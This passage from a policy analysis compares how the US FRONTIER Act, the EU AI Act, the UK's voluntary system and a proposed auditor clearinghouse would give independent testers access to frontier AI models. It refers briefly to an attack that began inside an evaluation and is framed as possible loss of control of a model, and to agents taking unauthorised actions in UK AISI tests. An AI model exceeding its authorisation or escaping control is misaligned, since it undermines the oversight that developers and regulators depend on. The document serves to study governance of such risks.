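After the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood Research could investigate only what OpenAI agreed to show them. California's SB 53 already required developers to report critical safety incidents. But the attack began inside an evaluation, and Goyal and colleagues explain that the law defines these incidents narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

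The FRONTIER Act's definition includes "loss of control" of a model and doesn't exclude control lost during a test. OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had lost control. The government could then have ordered a special assessment. A verifier could have asked for all the transcripts on the first day, and OpenAI couldn't have insisted on seven questions. OpenAI could still have argued that some records weren't reasonably necessary, and a court might have taken months to decide.

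Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House* (2026) describes another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of powerful AI systems. It covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and only systems that a company offers to others. Because of that wording, it might well not have covered the attack, even though its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach.

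### Where the bill stands

The FRONTIER Act had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors by September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that the bill's main sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and thought a floor vote might be possible in December. Then the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections. If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, it will lapse and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

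They may introduce something different. Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, published a revised outline on 19 November, but no new text had followed a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast. Ted Lieu, who will join the House leadership in January, is drafting his own bill on testing and audits. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) found bipartisan support for mandatory rules on frontier models, but considered the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported in December that President Trump, who could veto a bill, has resisted anything that might slow the industry.

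### Britain's voluntary system

The British government hasn't announced any plan to make testing compulsory. The AI minister defends the voluntary system on the grounds that UK AISI already gets early access to leading models. That defence is sound as long as the companies keep agreeing, but a legal duty would matter most if one of them refused.

Such a law would also be hard to write. eWeek notes that it would have to specify whether it covers only the underlying model or also an agent with tools, passwords and internet access. A duty that covered only the model might have missed the unauthorised actions in UK AISI's July tests.

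The table compares Britain's system with the European rules and the American bill.

| Rule | Who chooses the tester | What the developer must show | Who pays | Who may publish | What happens on refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 (in force) | European Commission | The model, including source code if asked | The EU, for its own staff | The Commission, within confidentiality rules | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
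| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Developer | "Appropriate" access, information and time | Left to the two sides | Left to the two sides | The developer may need another way to show that it obeys the Act |
| FRONTIER Act, annual audit (proposed) | Developer | Records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the audit | Developer, whatever the result | Developer, with redactions | Penalty of up to $1 million a day |
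| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier (proposed) | Developer, from those with a licence | Unredacted records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the assessment | Developer, under conflict-of-interest rules still to be written | Developer, with redactions that the government can review | Penalty of up to $1 million a day |
| UK system (voluntary) | UK AISI, with the developer's consent | Whatever the developer agrees to | British government | UK AISI, which keeps some results private | No legal penalty |

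Only Article 92 gives access to a tester that the developer neither chose nor agreed to.

### Taking the choice away from developers

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes that Congress create a federal clearinghouse to stop companies from choosing their own auditors. The clearinghouse would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards, oversee them, and assign an auditor to each audit. Developers that opted in would pay fees to the clearinghouse, which it would use to support auditors, including new firms.

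An auditor could then write a harsh report without fearing that the developer would hire someone else. The proposal resembles the reforms that made Gujarat's pollution auditors more truthful, though the clearinghouse could still favour audit firms that caused it no trouble.

The bigger weakness is that the fee is opt-in. A developer that expects a bad report has the most reason to stay out, so the clearinghouse might mostly examine companies with little to hide. Congress could fix this by keeping the FRONTIER Act's duty to undergo an assessment but letting the clearinghouse pick the verifier. As a smaller step, Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contract terms that would make it harder for companies to shop for a favourable auditor. They also want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that would have its standards approved by the government and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

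### Would companies do only what the law requires?

A company that must open its records might stop volunteering anything else. It could send a verifier a million pages of logs and have its engineers answer only the exact questions asked. The explanations that OpenAI's staff gave the Hugging Face investigators would be hard to compel.

A law can set a minimum level of access and still let companies offer more, and their current reasons for doing so would remain. If the law requires "reasonably necessary" access, the minimum also grows as testers' questions get harder, whereas a fixed list of documents would soon go out of date. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier's report would have to describe any important limit on what the verifier could see.

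The penalty also has to be large enough to deter companies. For a company that earns $50 billion a year, a penalty of $1 million a day comes to about 0.7% of annual revenue, and its managers might accept that to delay an embarrassing disclosure. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be $1.5 billion, more than four years of the American penalty for a single violation. But American courts could also order the company to comply.

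There is little direct evidence yet of how compelled access works in AI, since Article 92 has been enforceable for only a few months. Bank supervision gives some indication. American examiners had a legal right to see large banks' records before the financial crisis, but the New York Fed still deferred to the banks. A right of access can let testers see the evidence, but it won't make their managers willing to act on it.

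### Protecting secrets

Compulsory access would stop a developer from turning away a tester it doesn't trust with its secrets. Developers have reason to worry, because even ordinary queries can help an outsider copy a model or extract its training data, as Goyal and colleagues note.

The FRONTIER Act would let companies protect themselves without refusing access. For example, they could require auditors to read documents on the premises, and verifiers' reports held by the government would be exempt from freedom of information requests. Charnock and colleagues list further precautions common in other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically and logs of every file an auditor opens.

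The bill lets a developer restrict note-taking and copying during the annual audits, which would make it very hard to compare 1,200 long transcripts. The terms for licensed verifiers are better, because a developer could restrict them only in ways that are reasonable and narrowly tailored to protecting trade secrets and other confidential business information.

### Finding enough people

A government with a right to inspect a model still needs people who know what to look for. Article 92 partly meets this need by letting the Commission bring in outside experts. The FRONTIER Act would leave most of the work to private verifiers, who could subcontract specialised parts of it. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this approach, argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods faster than lawmakers can rewrite rules.

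There may be too few verifiers for a competitive market. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a piece in the opinion newsletter amuse on X, warns of a bottleneck, with only a few firms qualifying and developers waiting months for an appointment. It also acknowledges that the strictest duties would fall only on very large companies, and that the bill would have Congress's auditor study the market every year. A shortage would also hurt independence, because a developer's only realistic choice of verifier might be a firm it already works with closely.

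Under the bill, a shortage of verifiers would delay oversight rather than releases, at least at first. Very large developers wouldn't need a verifier until a year after the government licensed the first one with room for a client, so the duty would never begin if it licensed none. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the licensing rules would be due by 28 August. Even if the government licensed a verifier that same day, developers would have until late August 2028 to hire one.

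### When the government has interests of its own

Governments want their countries' AI companies to succeed, and they increasingly buy those companies' products. AP reported that Trump sees AI as critical for global competition and as an engine for the stock market. Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers would be licensed by an official appointed by the Secretary of Commerce, who serves in the president's cabinet. Verifiers might therefore fear losing their licences, even if they no longer feared losing clients.

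The Federation of American Scientists thinks this danger is growing because recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. That is one reason it wants private auditors to do the testing under federal oversight. But the clearinghouse would be a federal body too. Assigning auditors by lottery among the qualified firms, or by some other published rule, would give officials less room to steer a friendly auditor towards a favoured company. Representative Josh Gottheimer prefers mandatory government review and argues that third-party audits alone aren't enough, according to amuse on X. His approach would remove the developer's influence over the choice of tester, but would also leave more of the judgement to political officials.

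Findings would be harder to suppress if several governments received them. Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general, many of whom belong to a different party from the president, could choose to receive verifiers' reports. They could also sue a developer that refused access, even if the federal government preferred not to.

As introduced, though, the bill would stop states from imposing their own audit duties. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names Illinois's SB 315 among the laws the bill targets. If a federal official licensed only lenient verifiers, Illinois couldn't require a tougher audit. Trahan's November outline would instead keep state laws that protect people more than the federal one does.
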